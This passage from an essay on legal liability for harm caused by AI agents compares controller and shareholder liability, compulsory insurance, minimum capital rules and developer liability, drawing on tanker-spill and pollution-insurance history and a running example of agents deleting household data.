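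LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would go further and make the people who control a company liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, whether or not they own shares. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place, not when the harm occurred. If P's controllers omitted a check in March and sold the company before the agents wiped anything in June, they would still be liable. All their property would be at stake, so they would have reason to care about the full $5 million if they were rich enough.

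Both rules depend on finding out who controls an agent, and they could give untraceable agents an advantage. Fagan gives the example of an untraceable program that prepares tax returns. It could avoid tax on its own income and undercut traceable competitors until few were left. An agent whose owner avoided liability in the same way could also charge less, because its prices would not have to cover insurance. Stricter rules on control would increase this advantage unless banks and server companies refused to deal with untraceable agents.

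Proportional liability applies to shareholders instead of controllers. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, defend a rule under which shareholders pay any damages that exceed the company's net worth, in proportion to their holdings. P can pay $3 million of the $5 million loss, so someone with 10 percent of its shares would owe $200,000 of the remaining $2 million. A small investor would not owe more if other shareholders could not pay.

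LoPucki objects that collecting the money could take thousands of lawsuits, whereas a claim against the controller would usually take one. This is a serious problem for a public company but a minor one for a firm like P, which may have only a few shareholders. The register of owners that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps would help the households find those shareholders. P's shareholders could still put their shares in companies that own nothing else, and a court would then also have to look past those companies to their owners.

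### Insurance and minimum capital

P is unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium pays for losses it would otherwise leave with the households. If P buys $5 million of cover, that part is two-fifths of the premium when it has $3 million at stake and more than 98 percent when it has only $80,000 at stake.

A law could require P to buy this insurance. For a 10 percent chance of a $5 million loss, a fair premium is $500,000. If the insurer can see that a human approves every deletion, and this check removes the risk, P saves the whole premium by running it. P would then pay up to $500,000 for the check, which is also what the check is worth to society. But if the insurer can't observe the check, the premium is the same with or without it, and a fully insured P loses nothing when its agents wipe a household's data. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover can then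 make an injurer less careful than it would be without insurance.

*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004) reaches the same conclusion about what insurers can observe. Shavell (2005) models individuals but expects many of the results to apply to firms. An insurer could examine an agent's permissions and logs more easily than it could judge how well a tanker's crew would behave in a storm, but judging D's testing would be harder.

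A law could instead require deployers to own enough to pay for an accident. That would exclude P, which has $3 million, even if its agents earned enough to cover a $500,000 premium. A minimum capital requirement therefore excludes some firms whose work is worth more than the harm it causes. An insurance requirement would let those firms operate if an insurer will cover them.

American law has long combined the two approaches for oil tankers. Operators must have enough money or insurance to obtain a certificate of financial responsibility. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress raised the basic requirement from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's registered size. The mutual associations that insured most tankers threatened not to cover American routes, and some shipping companies announced a boycott. Brooks finds that the great majority stayed, partly because the old requirements remained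 in force until 1994.

Shipowners also exploited a loophole by changing operators, because a ship with a new operator could get another three years under the old rules. Applications for certificates rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994. A similar transition period for AI agents would give deployers an incentive to create thousands of companies before the deadline.

Shared failures could make insurance impossible to buy. An insurer that covered 100 firms like P could owe up to $500 million after a single flaw, so it would want other insurers to take some of the risk. American pollution insurance depended on such arrangements. At least a dozen insurers sold it in 1983, and more than 40 had joined a pool to spread the risk further, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*. London reinsurers then withdrew, and by the end of 1984 only about eight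 insurers were left worldwide, two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. If the law had required insurance, many factories could not have operated legally.

Insurers had similar doubts about AI at the start of 2026. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Some specialist insurers, however, sell policies for losses caused by AI errors. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping the total it will pay for failures of any one model, but such a cap would leave the households uncovered if all the deployers ran out of money at once.

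### The case against heavy developer liability

Making D pay for every shared flaw would give it the right incentive to test, but could also stop it from releasing useful models. Kovac (2021) warns in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* that liability could deter AI developers too much and hold back innovation.

The risk is greatest for published weights. Suppose each of the 100 deployers earns $1 million a year from D's model, and the model has a 10 percent chance per year of causing the $500 million loss. The benefit is $100 million a year and the average harm is $50 million a year, so society gains from having the model. But D gives the weights away and earns perhaps $5 million a year from support. If D had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $45 million a year on average and would not publish the weights, unless testing could bring the yearly chance of the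 loss below 1 percent.

A developer that kept its weights closed could cover the same liability by charging each deployer $600,000. Heavy liability would therefore push developers towards closed models. The households might welcome this, since closed models are easier to stop. Researchers and small firms that depend on free models would be worse off. The largest developers, which can best afford the capital, would face less competition.

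Kovac proposes relying on safety regulation before a system is released, because developers and deployers may be too poor for liability to deter them. Regulation works even against a firm with no money, provided the regulator knows what to require. But Shavell points out that a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm its agents still cause, so it may run too many of them.

Deployers might also become less careful if D is the obvious target for lawsuits. Brooks notes that a small contractor may take less care if it expects victims to pursue a rich company instead. P would have little reason to pay for a human check on deletions if the households always collected $5 million from D and D never asked P for a contribution. D's right to recover money from P would preserve some of P's incentive to take care, but only up to P's $3 million, or $80,000 if P had split its fleet and the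 courts respected the split.

Some oil companies that kept hiring independent carriers dealt with this by inspecting the ships at considerable expense. A developer with closed weights could similarly monitor deployers' agents, require limits on the agents' permissions and cut off any deployer that ignored the rules. D can't do this once it has published its weights, so it would be paying for carelessness it couldn't detect or prevent. A legislature could limit D's liability to flaws in the weights and leave P liable for the permissions it gave its agents. The households would then have to show which of the two had caused the damage, or persuade a court to presume it.
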